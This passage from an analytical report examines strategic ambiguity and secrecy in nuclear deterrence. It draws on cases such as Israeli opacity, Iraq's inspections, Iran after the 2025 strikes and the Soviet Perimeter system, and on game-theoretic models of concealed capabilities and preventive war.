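Israel comes closest to the model's armed state that stays silent. American scientists visited its reactor at Dimona several times between 1961 and 1969 and found no proof of a weapons programme. The historian Avner Cohen argues in *Israel and the Bomb* (1998) that Israel had nonetheless assembled its first crude devices just before the war of June 1967. On 26 September 1969 President Nixon met the Israeli prime minister, Golda Meir, alone at the White House. In Cohen's account, they reached an understanding that has lasted ever since: Israel would not test a weapon or announce that it had one, and the United States would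 stop pressing it to sign the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), which bars most countries from having nuclear weapons. The American visits to Dimona also ended.

No record of the conversation has been found, so Cohen and everyone else have had to infer its content from documents written before and after. Those documents support him on the American motive. In July 1969 Kissinger advised Nixon that the minimum American aim might be to stop Israel's possession of nuclear weapons from becoming an established fact in the eyes of the world. Israel had already promised not to be the first to "introduce" nuclear weapons to the Middle East. In 1968 Yitzhak Rabin, then ambassador in Washington, had explained that a weapon nobody had tested or advertised did not count as introduced, a definition that suited the American aim.

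Or Rabinowitz's *Bargaining on Nuclear Tests* (2014) accepts this outline but treats the understanding as one of several Cold War bargains in which Washington tolerated a friendly state's programme provided that it did not test. On this reading, the promise not to test mattered more than silence. Cohen has also argued that opacity has outlived its purpose and damages Israeli democracy by keeping a vital policy out of public debate. Israeli strategists such as Emily Landau have defended it as a way to deter enemies without provoking an arms race. JURIST's commentary *Iran, Israel, and the Risks of Nuclear War* (2026) recommends replacing ambiguity with "selective nuclear disclosure" to make Israel's threats more believable.

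Israel has behaved as the model predicts an armed state would, but for a different reason. Washington did not suspect Israel of being the crazy type. Disclosure would have risked prompting other states to arm, embarrassed Washington over its policy on the spread of nuclear weapons, and pushed Arab governments to seek a Soviet guarantee. Uncertainty also does little to deter Israel's rivals, because they have assumed for decades that it is armed. The lack of an official admission makes it easier for them to avoid responding.

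Israel's nuclear weapons have a mixed record as a deterrent. Egypt and Syria attacked in October 1973, though they aimed mainly at territory Israel had occupied in 1967. Iran fired missiles at Israel in April and October 2024. An Iranian commentator cited by Zimmt (2026), in *From Nuclear Threshold to Nuclear Weapons*, took the 2024 attacks as proof that Israel's nuclear weapons had been no use against Iran, but a weapon of last resort may prevent an invasion without preventing a missile raid. Ambiguity clearly did not save Israel the cost of building the bomb, since by Cohen's dating it had one before the understanding existed.

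### Iraq

Benson and Wen trace the phrase "deterrence by doubt" to General Hamdani, a commander in Iraq's Republican Guard, who used it to explain why Saddam Hussein stayed vague about his chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. Baliga and Sjöström treat Iraq in the late 1990s as an unarmed state that hid its weakness. They cite Kevin Woods and his co-authors, who drew on interviews and captured Iraqi records to report that Saddam told his inner circle the weapons were gone but refused to remove all doubt, because he thought the truth would encourage his enemies to attack.

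Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer read the Iraqi records differently in her 2020 article *Cheater's Dilemma*, finding that Baghdad had tried and failed to prove it was disarmed. In 1991 Iraq secretly destroyed most of its banned weapons and kept poor records of having done so. Explaining the gaps later meant admitting earlier lies, and each admission gave its opponents new grounds to suspect that more was hidden and to keep sanctions in place. Many of Saddam's officials also went on withholding documents and obstructing inspectors after orders to stop, because they were unsure whether he really wanted them to cooperate and feared being punished if they guessed wrong.

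By 2003 it had become hard for Iraq to look innocent. That February Colin Powell, the US secretary of state, played the UN Security Council an intercepted call in which an Iraqi officer ordered the words "nerve agents" removed from radio instructions. To American analysts this sounded like a cover-up, but Woods and his co-authors later concluded that the regime had been trying to make sure it complied with UN resolutions.

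That conclusion comes from the same researchers who reported Saddam's refusal to remove all doubt, and both findings can be true. Saddam feared Iran as well as the United States, and he may have wanted to satisfy inspectors without showing Iran that he was weak. But on the main question, Braut-Hegghammer's argument is more convincing. A policy of deliberate doubt cannot explain why Iraq handed over so many documents after 1995 or readmitted inspectors in 2002. The evidence for such a policy also relies heavily on what captured officials said after the regime had fallen.

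In the model, an unarmed state can end all doubt by letting inspectors in, but it refuses because it fears opportunists. If Braut-Hegghammer is right, Iraq let inspectors in and the doubt remained. The United States and its allies invaded in March 2003, partly because they suspected Iraq was armed. In the model, too, doubt can fail to prevent an attack, especially when a big power believes it is facing the crazy type.

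### India and Pakistan around 1990

India exploded a nuclear device in 1974 and called the test peaceful. By 1990 Pakistan could probably assemble a bomb, but neither country admitted to having nuclear weapons. That spring a revolt in Indian-controlled Kashmir brought the two countries close to war. Devin Hagerty argued that first-strike uncertainty, which Wu later applied to China, deterred both governments from going to war.

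Hagerty's account fits deterrence by doubt well, but as with China, the absence of an attack does not prove that doubt prevented one. Some officials who dealt with the crisis later said neither government had wanted a war, and American mediation may also have helped. The case counts against the idea that ambiguity replaces weapons, because India and Pakistan kept building them while their programmes were ambiguous, then tested openly in May 1998.

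### Iran since June 2025

Before June 2025 Iran was nearly the opposite of an ambiguous state. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN body that checks compliance with the NPT, inspected its facilities almost every day. Its enriched uranium was also public knowledge, and Zimmt estimates that Iran could have made weapons-grade material in under two weeks and a first weapon within months. Iran tried to deter its enemies mainly by threatening to take those last steps if they went too far. *What Good Is a Nuclear Threshold Capability* (2026), a study of Iranian policy from 2023 onwards, calls this "deterrence by proliferation", distinguishes it from deterrence by doubt, and concludes that it failed. As Iran's allies and missiles proved weaker than expected in 2024, its leaders came to see the programme as a target to protect and stopped using it as a threat.

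Israel attacked Iranian nuclear facilities between 13 and 24 June 2025, and the United States bombed three of them on 22 June. The IAEA withdrew its inspectors for their safety, and in July Iran suspended cooperation with the agency by law. The attacks therefore partly caused the ambiguity that followed.

The last firm figures for Iran's enriched uranium date from the first day of the strikes. The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026) puts the stock that day at 9,874.9 kg, including 440.9 kg enriched to 60 per cent, of which inspectors had verified 432.9 kg. Weapons-grade uranium is enriched to about 90 per cent. By an IAEA yardstick cited in Dawn's *UN nuclear watchdog report says Iran must allow inspections*, the 440.9 kg would be enough for ten weapons if enriched further.

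Inspectors have not been able to verify any of that material since. By June 2026 the only declared site they had re-entered during the reporting period was the Bushehr power station. Thirteen of Iran's 22 declared facilities were undamaged by the 2025 strikes, but inspectors could not enter ten of these, all outside Bushehr. The IAEA did not know the exact location of a new enrichment plant at Isfahan, which Iran said had been attacked. It also did not know how many centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium, Iran had, because since February 2021 it had been denied access to the workshops that make them.

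There are some clues to where Iran's most highly enriched uranium is. In February 2026 the IAEA noticed regular traffic in satellite pictures of a tunnel entrance at Isfahan, where Iran had stored some of it. The agency's director general, Rafael Grossi, said in June that there was a "widespread impression" that the stockpile was still near there (The Times of Israel's *UN agency can’t confirm Iran hasn’t diverted nuclear material from peaceful activity*). But Iran may have moved some of it. As the first strikes began in 2025, Iran told the IAEA that it had already taken "special measures" to protect its nuclear material, and promised to explain them later (Arms Control Association's *Is There a Way to Rebuild IAEA Safeguards in Iran*).

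In the newest IAEA report, dated 13 November 2026, inspectors still could not locate the 440.9 kg or a further 8,599.6 kg of less enriched uranium, and Grossi could not rule out that Iran had diverted some of it from peaceful use, according to The Business Times' *Iran extends shutout of nuclear work with US war deadlocked*. In September the IAEA's board had referred Iran to the Security Council for the first time in 20 years (Hürriyet Daily News, *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections*). On 19 November the United States, Britain, France and Germany accused Tehran of "stonewalling" (Murphy (2026), *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume*). Ten days later Iran's nuclear chief, Mohammad Eslami, replied that the IAEA could not demand inspections while refusing to condemn the strikes (The Times of Israel, *Iran says UN watchdog cannot demand inspections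 without condemning strikes*, 2026).

### Ambiguity as an Iranian policy

Some Iranians now want to keep the ambiguity on purpose. *اینک نوبت ابهام هستهای است* ("Now it is the turn of nuclear ambiguity"), a commentary in the newspaper Javan, argues that two decades of openness gave Iran's enemies a list of targets. It recommends that Iran neither seek the bomb openly nor promise never to have it. Iran would stay in the NPT in name while quietly reducing what it tells inspectors, so that uncertainty becomes the deterrent. Zamirirad (2026), in *Irans Nukleardoktrin im Wandel*, describes a change in doctrine from calculated latency, meaning the ability to build a bomb without building one, to calculated ambiguity.

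Others want the bomb itself, including 71 members of parliament who called for nuclear weapons in September 2025. Ahmad Naderi, who sits on the parliament's presidium, saw ambiguity as only a stage on the way to a test. The old argument for restraint was that building a bomb would bring an attack, and Tehran Times' *After the strikes, Iran rethinks the nuclear threshold* observes that the attack has now come anyway. The second war also killed the Supreme Leader, Ali Khamenei, who had forbidden nuclear weapons on religious grounds. The secretary of Iran's Supreme National Security Council has said that a change of doctrine is under discussion but no decision has been made.

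Iran's experience appears to support the model's warning about transparency, but it is an imperfect test. Inspectors could see that Iran was close to a bomb but did not have one, its enemies attacked, and more Iranians now want a bomb. The bombing changed their minds more than the inspections did, and it might have happened without any inspectors. Israel and the United States were also trying to stop a future bomb, whereas in the model the attacker's gain does not depend on what B might build later.

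Doubt has not protected Iran so far. When the United States and Israel attacked again on 28 February 2026, inspectors had been unable to verify its stockpile for eight months. ELIAMEP (2026), a Greek think tank, concluded that Iran's ambiguity had become a reason for war for opponents willing to break the rules. The model is consistent with this, because under ambiguity it predicts attacks by hawks and by opportunists with enough to gain. But the model is hard to test, because it predicts an attack about half the time in the worked example and nobody can observe the attacks that doubt may have prevented.

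The prediction that ambiguity reduces arming is still open, since nobody outside Iran can tell whether it has decided to build a weapon. Zimmt finds a growing belief in Tehran that control of the Strait of Hormuz, through which much of the world's oil passes, is a better strategic asset than the nuclear option. This points towards restraint, because in the model a state with another way to hurt its attackers benefits less from the bomb, so κ is higher and the state is less likely to invest.

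### Inspectors who make mistakes, and more than one rival

Baliga and Sjöström assumed perfect inspectors to study the incentives alone. Real inspectors can count declared uranium accurately, but they have much more trouble showing that a country has nothing undeclared. Inspectors gave Dimona a clean report while Israel was building a bomb, and they could not clear Iraq even though it had given up its weapons.

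Imperfect inspections weaken the model's case against inspecting. If inspectors sometimes miss weapons, an opportunist who reads a clean report still can't be certain that the target is unarmed, so the target keeps some protection and has less need to arm. But Iraq's experience suggests that a state that opens up and still cannot prove its innocence bears the burden of inspection without gaining any trust. Iran's experience also suggests that inspectors' findings can help an attacker choose where to strike or justify the attack. The model leaves out this danger because its inspectors reveal only whether the target is armed.

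In the model, arming is also a single step that succeeds or fails. Baliga and Sjöström acknowledged that real programmes have several stages, and that a state partway through may be the most tempting target. Iran was partway through in 2025.

The most serious problem is the assumption of a single adversary. Israel was managing American disapproval and Arab hostility at once, and its silence served a different purpose with each. Saddam had reason to look dangerous to Iran and harmless to the United States. *Strategic ambiguity about military capacity with multiple adversaries* models this kind of problem, with one rival inclined to attack a weak country and another inclined to attack a country that is growing strong. Ambiguity can then be a stable choice, depending on how hawkish the rivals are and how good their intelligence is. But both rivals see the same refusal to answer, and the doubt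 that deters one can provoke the other. Iraq could have tried to reassure Washington privately while keeping Iran guessing, but after a decade of false Iraqi declarations, Washington was unlikely to believe it.

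## Secret capabilities that deter only if revealed

A secret weapon may deter an attacker who suspects that it exists, but it can't deter one who has never thought of it. In Stanley Kubrick's satire *Dr. Strangelove* (1964), a rogue American general sends bombers to attack the Soviet Union, and the Soviet ambassador then reveals that his country has a "doomsday machine" that will respond to any nuclear attack by destroying all life on earth. Dr. Strangelove, a presidential adviser, objects that such a machine is pointless if it is kept secret, and the ambassador replies that his government was going to announce it on Monday.

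### Perimeter

The Soviet Union later built a system somewhat like the film's and kept it secret. The system, known as Perimeter or Dead Hand, went on duty in 1985. Thompson (2009), in *Inside the Apocalyptic Soviet Doomsday Machine*, described how it worked, relying mainly on Valery Yarynich, a retired colonel who had helped build it. A senior official would switch it on in a crisis. Sensors then monitored ground tremors, radiation and air pressure for signs of a nuclear explosion on Soviet soil. If they detected one, the system checked whether it still had a link to the General Staff. If it did, and 15 minutes to an hour passed with no further signs of attack, it shut down. If the link was dead, it gave launch authority to whoever was on duty in a protected bunker. If that person decided to retaliate, special missiles would take off and radio launch orders to the surviving Soviet weapons.

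Unlike the film's machine, Perimeter left the last decision to a human. But the Soviet government kept it secret, which was the mistake Dr. Strangelove complained about. George Shultz, the US secretary of state for most of the Reagan presidency, told Thompson he had never heard of it, and neither had the Soviet Union's own lead arms negotiator. The United States told Moscow all about its rough equivalent, an airborne command post whose crew could order a launch if the commanders on the ground were dead. The journalist David Hoffman recalled in West Hawaii Today (2012) that Yarynich thought it was "utter stupidity" to hide Perimeter. The system became public only in the early 1990s, after Yarynich described it to Bruce Blair, an American researcher.

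Thompson attributes the secrecy partly to fear that the Americans would find a way to disable the system. But Yarynich and another former official, Alexander Zheleznyakov, told him that Perimeter's main purpose was to restrain Soviet leaders. After the United States put Pershing II missiles in West Germany in late 1983, Soviet planners expected only 10 to 15 minutes' warning of an attack. A leader who saw an ambiguous radar signal could switch on the system and wait, confident that someone would retaliate even if he died.

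This explanation rests on the memories of two men, one of whom was proud of the system, though the explanation fits its design. A system meant to calm a country's own leaders can work in secret. But because this one was secret, an American planner could still have believed that killing the Soviet leadership would prevent retaliation. Washington also could not be reassured by this safeguard against false alarms, because it did not know the safeguard existed.

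### The dilemma

Moscow could probably have announced Perimeter without making it useless. Clandestine capabilities, however, depend on secrecy to work. Green and Long (2017), in *Invisible Doomsday Machines*, give the example of alleged American efforts to stop North Korean missiles before launch by hacking or jamming them. If North Korea knew which flaws the Americans were exploiting, it could fix them.

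If the United States hides such a capability, North Korea will not take it into account. If it announces the capability without proof, North Korea may not believe it, as a general in the film dismisses the doomsday machine as "an obvious commie trick". If it offers proof, North Korea may learn enough to make the capability useless. Robert Work, then US deputy secretary of defence, summarised the Pentagon's policy in 2016: "We will reveal for deterrence, and we will conceal for war-fighting advantage." This does not settle which capabilities to reveal and which to conceal.

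Green and Long (2020), in *Conceal or Reveal?*, propose two conditions. A state is more likely to reveal a capability if it has, or could develop, another way to do the same job, and if the rival will struggle to counter it. A rough inequality shows how the conditions combine. Let *G* be the political gain from revealing the capability and *W* its value in a war. Let *u* be the share of that value that nothing else could supply, and *r* the chance that the rival counters it in time. Revealing it pays if

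*G* > *r* × *u* × *W*.

Suppose *G* is 10 and *W* is 100. If the capability is irreplaceable (*u* = 1) and the rival has a 90 per cent chance of countering it once revealed, the state loses 90 on average by revealing it, so it should hide it. If substitutes could supply 80 per cent of the capability's value and the rival has a 20 per cent chance of countering it, the average loss is 4, so the state should reveal it. An irreplaceable capability may also be worth revealing if the rival is very unlikely to counter it, since a 5 per cent chance makes the average loss 5.

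The value of revealing a capability also depends on timing. In a podcast from the journal International Security (2021), Long said that in a major war a state will simply use what it has. In a crisis, revealing a capability may make the rival back down, but the rival can fix the flaw and return to the dispute two years later. He therefore thinks revealing works best in long peacetime competition, when it can influence which weapons the rival builds. Jensen, Atalan and Mutlu see more use for it in a crisis. In *Competition in the Shadow of Technology*, they used formal models and historical cases to identify three situations in which a state might reveal a secret capability: as a substitute for military action, to reduce the risk in a test of nerve, or to make up for weakness on the battlefield. Long's objection applies least to the second, since a state close to nuclear war may think two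 years of peace are worth the loss of a capability.

### Submarines, Canopy Wing and the Korean airliner

In the 1960s the United States became very good at tracking Soviet missile submarines, and it kept this secret. Tracking gave Washington warning of Soviet preparations for war that it could not easily get in other ways. Washington also expected that the Soviets could make their submarines quieter if they learned of the tracking. Both of Green and Long's conditions therefore favoured secrecy.

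A spy ring led by John Walker of the US Navy leaked the secret anyway. When the ring was exposed in 1985, the navy's top officer said the greatest potential damage was to anti-submarine warfare, the Los Angeles Times (1985) reported. Long links the leak to a radical change in Soviet practice. Moscow gave its submarines longer-range missiles and kept them close to home, where it could protect them. The leak may not have been the only cause. Holmes (2020), in *Article Review 145*, notes that the Soviet navy had long preferred defence and that longer-range missiles allowed it to act on that preference. Still, the United States lost much of its ability to track the submarines, which it had not chosen to reveal, and took years to recover.

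By the 1980s the United States had regained some of its ability to track Soviet submarines, and this time its admirals discussed it openly in Congress. The main change was in the second condition, because Washington now believed that the Soviets could not build truly quiet submarines even if they knew they needed them. A former policymaker told Green and Long that the aim was to show Moscow that "the mountain" of American military and industrial power was too high to climb. Long thinks this was fairly effective. The case is the best documented of the four that Green and Long discuss, since it rests partly on public testimony. The admirals were advertising a threat to the force that Moscow relied on for retaliation. This may have helped the United States in the competition, but it also gave the Soviet Union more reason to fear a first strike.

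The evidence for Canopy Wing is much weaker. This was allegedly an American programme of the early 1980s to disrupt Soviet military command, including command of nuclear forces. *Thermonuclear Cyberwar* (Gartzke and Lindsay, 2016) lists some of its supposed methods, such as short-circuiting equipment with microscopic carbon fibres and using computer-simulated voices to give Soviet submarines false orders. Under Green and Long's conditions, it was clearly worth keeping secret, because it offered a large and unusual advantage that the Soviets could remove fairly easily. They may have done so in the mid-1980s.

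However, Green and Long's account comes from East German intelligence sources, and Gartzke and Lindsay's comes from documents that an East German officer obtained, allegedly from someone in NATO, so the two accounts do not independently confirm each other. Even if the programme existed as described, the reason it was kept secret is an inference.

In September 1983 a Soviet fighter shot down a Korean airliner, Flight 007, and the Soviet government lied about it. The Reagan administration exposed the lie by revealing that it had intercepted Soviet air-defence communications. Intercepting low-level voice traffic was useful to the Americans but far from unique. Changing procedures and codes would have been expensive for the Soviets, and Green and Long expected the powerful, slow-moving air-defence service to resist an overhaul. The case fits both conditions, but Green and Long say only that these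 "may have been" the reason for the decision. The administration also revealed the secret to embarrass a rival, so the case gives little evidence about deterrence.

### Showing the effect and hiding the mechanism

Stealth aircraft suggest a way around the dilemma. According to Green and Long, in the 1980s the United States let the Soviet Union know that it could build aircraft that radar would struggle to detect, but misled it about how they worked. French intelligence had obtained a dossier showing what Western technology the KGB, the Soviet intelligence service, was trying to steal, so the Americans could plant false information where the Soviets would look for it. In 1988 the CIA judged that the Soviets knew enough about stealth to anticipate the threat, but had no evidence that they had built a system to counter it.

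Much of this account comes from one of the main planners of the deception campaign, who cited unclassified sources. The CIA's assessment is better evidence that the Soviets had no countermeasure than that deception was the reason, since stealth was hard to counter and the Soviets might have failed even with accurate information.

Holmes argues that a state can reveal what a weapon does without revealing the technical data. For example, a navy might demonstrate that it can hit ships at a certain range while saying nothing about its sensors. This should work well with missiles, because a rival who sees one hit its target still has to work out how to stop it. It works less well with hacking, because a convincing demonstration may show the victim which flaw was exploited.

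Mahnken (2020) argues in *Selective Disclosure* that a state can exploit its rival's reaction to a revealed capability. He says a government should consider how important the rival thinks the capability is, how the rival's bureaucracy will respond, how quickly and at what cost the rival could produce a counter, and how soon the revealing state could take the next step. In a shorter War on the Rocks article with the same title, he counts the unveilings of the F-117 and B-2 stealth aircraft as successes against the Soviet Union. He also suggests showing rivals abandoned projects so that they waste money countering them, and hinting at capabilities that may not exist.

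A state can drop such hints whether or not it has the capabilities, but if it is caught bluffing, it will find it harder to convince rivals of the capabilities it does have. Another of Mahnken's suggestions is more dangerous. He thinks it might help the United States if China and Russia worried about the security of their nuclear deterrents, because they would then spend less on conventional forces. But they might instead build more nuclear weapons or prepare to launch on warning, which would be bad for strategic stability. Mahnken also warns that rivals who don't know about secret American capabilities may be too confident of winning a war, which is a good reason to reveal some of them.

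In *Correspondence* (2020), an exchange with Green and Long, Allison and Herzog warn that revealing a capability could spread the technology. A rival who cannot counter a weapon may still copy it, and engineers who learn that an idea works know it is worth pursuing. Green and Long's theory can account for part of this objection if copying counts as a rival's response. It has more difficulty with third countries, which may learn from a disclosure aimed at someone else. How much this matters depends on the technology. A country that learns that stealth works still needs an advanced aircraft industry to build it, whereas a victim who finds hostile software on its computers already has a copy.

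Keeping everything hidden also causes practical problems. Holmes points out that crews may use a weapon badly if they could not practise with it under realistic conditions. The United States limits access to its most secret programmes so strictly that very few officials know about all of them. According to Green and Long, many participants in classified war games hear only that a capability exists and will work, which one wargamer called "magic pixie dust". Leaders who know so little about a capability can hardly judge whether to reveal it.

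### Hacking a rival's nuclear command

Under Green and Long's conditions, a state should almost never reveal a capability that is irreplaceable and easy to counter. Gartzke and Lindsay argue that one such capability, hacking a rival's nuclear command system, could make nuclear war more likely if kept secret. That system consists of the sensors, headquarters and communications that the rival's leaders use to detect an attack and order a response.

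A state loses little by displaying its nuclear missiles, because its rival has no reliable defence against them. But a hacker who shows how he got into a network will probably lose access to it. Stuxnet, the software that sabotaged Iran's uranium enrichment, took years and hundreds of millions of dollars to develop, and defenders patched the flaws it used within weeks of its discovery. Gartzke and Lindsay use the term "cyber commitment problem" for the difficulty of revealing such an advantage without losing it.

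Suppose two nuclear states are in a crisis and one has secretly gained the ability to block the other's launch orders. The attacker knows it has less to fear from war, so it stands firm. The victim believes its deterrent still works, so it may stand firm too. If the attacker revealed its ability, the victim might back down, but it might also repair its launch system.

In an invented example of how much the secrecy matters, a side gains 1 if only its rival backs down, loses 1 if only it backs down, and gets 0 if both do. If neither backs down, they go to war and each loses 20. A side then does better by standing firm only if the chance that its rival will also stand firm is below 5 per cent. In the equilibrium where both sides are equally unsure, each stands firm 5 per cent of the time, so the chance of war is 0.05 × 0.05, or 0.25 per cent.

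If one side now gains a secret hack that would prevent retaliation 96 per cent of the time, its expected loss from war falls from 20 to 0.8. That is less than the 1 it would lose by backing down alone, so it always stands firm. The victim, unaware of the hack, still stands firm 5 per cent of the time, so the chance of war rises to 5 per cent, twenty times what it was. If the victim knew about the hack and could not repair the system, it would always back down, and there would be no war.

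Suspicion could have the same effect. In the example, a victim who thought there was more than a 5 per cent chance of such a hack would always back down. Gartzke and Lindsay's statement that "secret capabilities cannot deter" is therefore too strong. They accept that nuclear states will come to suspect rivals of hacking them and may become more cautious as a result, but they expect these states to underestimate the danger.

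They also consider what happens if the victim detects an intrusion, or wrongly thinks it has.

| | No real intrusion | Real intrusion |
|---|---|---|
| Victim detects nothing | Deterrence holds | High risk of war |
| Victim detects an intrusion but cannot fix it | Rival can bluff | Attacker can coerce the victim |
| Victim believes it has fixed the problem | Hostility may escalate | Hostility may escalate |

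In the middle row, the victim may also decide to launch its weapons before it loses the ability to use them. Many other writers worry most about this danger, but Gartzke and Lindsay think an undetected intrusion is worse. They expect the risk to be greatest when a state with strong hackers faces a weaker state that cannot detect them, as with the United States and North Korea.

The argument depends on nuclear forces being fairly transparent before anyone hacks them, and Gartzke and Lindsay overstate how transparent they are. American guesses about Soviet missiles in 1961 showed that rivals could disagree badly about the balance of power without any hacking. The argument also assumes that a state could enter a nuclear command system, stay hidden and be confident that its attack would work. Lindsay (2019) later stressed how difficult it is to gain covert control of such systems. *A Game Theoretic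 Model of Thermonuclear Cyberwar*, from Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, addresses part of this problem by adding an uncertain cyber capability to a standard model of a nuclear crisis.

### A wargame with a secret exploit

There is no public record of a nuclear crisis in which one side had secretly disabled the other's command system, so Schneider, Schechter and Shaffer (2023), in *Hacking Nuclear Stability*, ran a wargame with 580 players in 115 teams. Each team acted as the cabinet of a nuclear state in a dispute with an equally strong neighbour. Some teams had a cyber exploit that would probably stop the neighbour from launching nuclear weapons, some learned that the neighbour had such an exploit against them, and the rest were in both situations or neither. In the first scenario the neighbour took over a disputed region, and in the second it invaded and was considering a nuclear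 strike.

No team used nuclear weapons in the first scenario. In the second, 21 per cent of teams with an exploit and no vulnerability used nuclear weapons, as did 11 per cent of teams with both. No team without an exploit used them. Many players on vulnerable teams said the vulnerability made them more cautious because they doubted their own weapons would work.

This supports Gartzke and Lindsay's claim that a hidden advantage makes the attacker bolder. It does not test their claim that a victim unaware of the advantage will be overconfident, because the organisers told vulnerable teams about the flaw. The percentages come from only a handful of teams, and Schneider and her co-authors deliberately made the exploit more powerful than a real one was likely to be. The teams did not play against a live opponent, so the game could not show whether two sides would have stood firm against each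 other.

Some vulnerable teams tried to protect their ability to retaliate by automating launches or giving launch authority to lower-level commanders. One planned to emphasise its "dead hand orders" to deter an attack. Another, which had both an exploit and a vulnerability, authorised commanders to retaliate with nuclear weapons if its command system was successfully attacked, even without a nuclear attack. Unlike the Soviet government with Perimeter, this team planned to tell its rival about the policy. But its commanders could have started a nuclear war over a hack, or over a technical fault they mistook for one.

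## Hidden build-ups, misjudged strength and preventive war

War destroys things that both sides could have kept, so there should always be a settlement that both would prefer to fighting. In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, Fearon (1995) asked why governments that understand this still fail to reach one. Part of his answer is that each side has private information and reasons to misstate it.

Suppose A and B dispute a prize worth 100, and a war would cost each of them 10. Whatever their chances of winning, their expected gains from war add up to 80, which leaves 20 that they could share by not fighting. But each side acts on its own estimate of its chance of winning, and if the two estimates add up to more than 1.2, no division of the prize will satisfy both.

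### A secret build-up in numbers

Now suppose B may have armed in secret. B wins a war with probability 0.7 if it has armed and 0.3 if it hasn't, so it expects 60 from war if armed and 20 if unarmed. A makes one offer, and B either accepts it or fights.

If A offers 60, B accepts whether or not it is armed, and A keeps 40. If A offers 20, an unarmed B accepts and A keeps 80, but an armed B fights and A can expect only 20. Let *q* be the chance that B is armed. The low offer is then worth

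80(1 − *q*) + 20*q* = 80 − 60*q*,

which is more than 40 whenever *q* is below two thirds. At even odds the low offer is worth 50, so A makes it, and war follows half the time. A has not miscalculated. It is taking a sensible gamble, although a split of 70 for an armed B and 30 for A would have left both better off than war.

B could tell A that it is armed, but an unarmed B would say the same thing to raise A's offer from 20 to 60, so A has no reason to believe it. Proof would be more convincing, but in this example an armed B gains nothing by providing proof, because B gets 60 whether it fights or accepts the high offer. If showing A the weapons cut B's chance of winning from 0.7 to 0.6, B would lose 10 by showing them.

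Fearon's historical example is the war between Russia and Japan in 1904. Russian leaders were almost certain they would win. The Japanese chief of staff put his country's chances at fifty-fifty, provided that it attacked at once. Japan had much better intelligence about Russian forces in the region, and it knew how far its own army had improved. Most historians think Japan would have accepted a compromise, but the Tsar saw no need to offer a serious one to a weaker country. Japan could not change his mind, because the Russians would not have believed its claims about the quality of its army, and explaining how it planned to win would have helped them stop it.

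Fearon points out that a costly signal, such as mobilising troops, may itself increase the risk of war, because the signals that best separate resolute states from bluffing ones are often dangerous.

Erik Gartzke objected in *War Is in the Error Term* (1999) that Fearon's conditions are necessary for war but not sufficient. Most rivals keep military secrets, and most of the time they don't fight. The example supports his objection, because A makes the same offer in every case, and whether war follows depends on something that neither A nor a later historian with A's information could have predicted. So the argument can show that secrecy makes war more likely, but it explains much less well why a particular war broke out.

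### Choosing to keep a rival guessing

Fearon takes the hidden information as given. Meirowitz and Sartori (2008), in *Strategic Uncertainty as a Cause of War*, showed how states can create it. In their models, neither side has secrets at the start. Each decides how much to invest in its forces before bargaining, and each has an incentive to keep the other unsure of its resulting strength, even though this creates a risk of war.

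The same example shows how this can happen. Suppose arming costs B 10 and A can't see whether B has armed. If A were sure that B never armed, it would offer 20, and B would do better to arm and fight. If A were sure that B always armed, it would offer 60, and B could save the 10 and still take the offer. Since neither belief can last, in equilibrium B arms two times in three, A makes the high offer three times in four, and they go to war one time in six.

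If A could see everything, B would always arm, A would always offer 60, and there would be no war. Full disclosure also encouraged arming in the model of inspections. On average, A earns 40 and B earns 50 with or without secrecy, so neither gains from openness. This result depends on A making the only offer. If B could keep some of what peace saves, it would have more reason to show its weapons.

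### Attacking a programme that may not exist

A state that suspects a rival of secretly building a decisive weapon may attack before the weapon is ready. Fearon explained that preventive war can arise even when states hide nothing from each other, because nothing can hold a rising state to a promise not to use its future strength to demand more. The declining state may therefore fight now to avoid the terms it fears it would have to accept later.

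Debs and Monteiro (2014), in *Known Unknowns*, added that a state chooses whether to build a weapon. If its rival could see that decision, the threat of an attack would deter the state from building, and there would be no war. The danger of war comes from programmes that the rival might miss.

In their model, a target decides whether to start a programme, and a watcher detects it with some probability. The table applies their formulas to invented numbers. A programme costs the target 10. An undetected programme later leaves the watcher 40 worse off, and a preventive attack leaves the watcher 20 worse off than keeping the peace.

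| Chance of detecting a programme | Target starts one | Watcher attacks | Share of attacks that are mistaken |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 57% | 71% | 40% |
| 50% | 67% | 67% | 25% |
| 70% | 77% | 62% | 6% |
| 75% or more | 0% | 0% | none |

The watcher in this model never gets a false alarm, so every mistaken war starts when it finds nothing but attacks anyway because it can't be sure there was nothing to find. Better detection makes attacks rarer and more accurate. But until detection reaches 75 per cent, improving it also makes programmes more common, since a watcher that trusts its intelligence is more willing to wait. Above 75 per cent, the target is so likely to be caught that it doesn't start a programme, and the watcher knows this.

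Debs and Monteiro built the model with the 2003 invasion of Iraq in mind, but it can also explain why the United States did not attack North Korea. North Korea could bombard American allies with conventional weapons, so they argue that attacking it would have been worse for the United States than letting it acquire a nuclear bomb.

Bas and Coe (2012), in *Arms Diffusion and War*, studied a case in which secrecy seems to have had the opposite effect. The United States knew that the Soviet Union was trying to build an atomic bomb, and senior officials seriously considered attacking it first. But American intelligence expected a Soviet test by about 1953, with only a small chance of one in 1951 or 1952. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949. Washington had been putting off a very expensive war until the threat was closer, but it did not know when that moment had come because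 Moscow hid its progress.

Other historians think the United States held back because it had sent most of its army home and had too few bombs, or because an unprovoked attack seemed immoral. Bas and Coe reply that it rebuilt its forces in only two years once it decided to, so it may have been weak in 1949 because it thought it had time. They accept that the evidence fits either explanation.

These two arguments about secrecy conflict less than they appear to. Hiding progress keeps an observer calm if it starts out believing that the bomb is years away, but finding nothing doesn't reassure an observer that already suspects the bomb is close. A state that benefits from secrecy early in its programme may therefore regret it later, when it wants to prove that it has stopped.

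*A Dynamic Theory of Nuclear Proliferation and Preventive War* (Bas and Coe, 2016) models a state that watches another's nuclear programme over time through imperfect intelligence and attacks only once a bomb seems imminent. Bad luck can lead to a surprise bomb or a mistaken war. According to Chicago Policy Review's *Nuclear Dynamics and Conflicting Effects of Foreign Policy Initiatives*, Bas and Coe tested the model on 219 cases. Preventive attacks occurred in about 6 per cent of cases in which intelligence put the bomb less than four years away, and in 1.9 per cent of the others. States were more than 14 times as likely to seriously consider an attack when the bomb seemed near.

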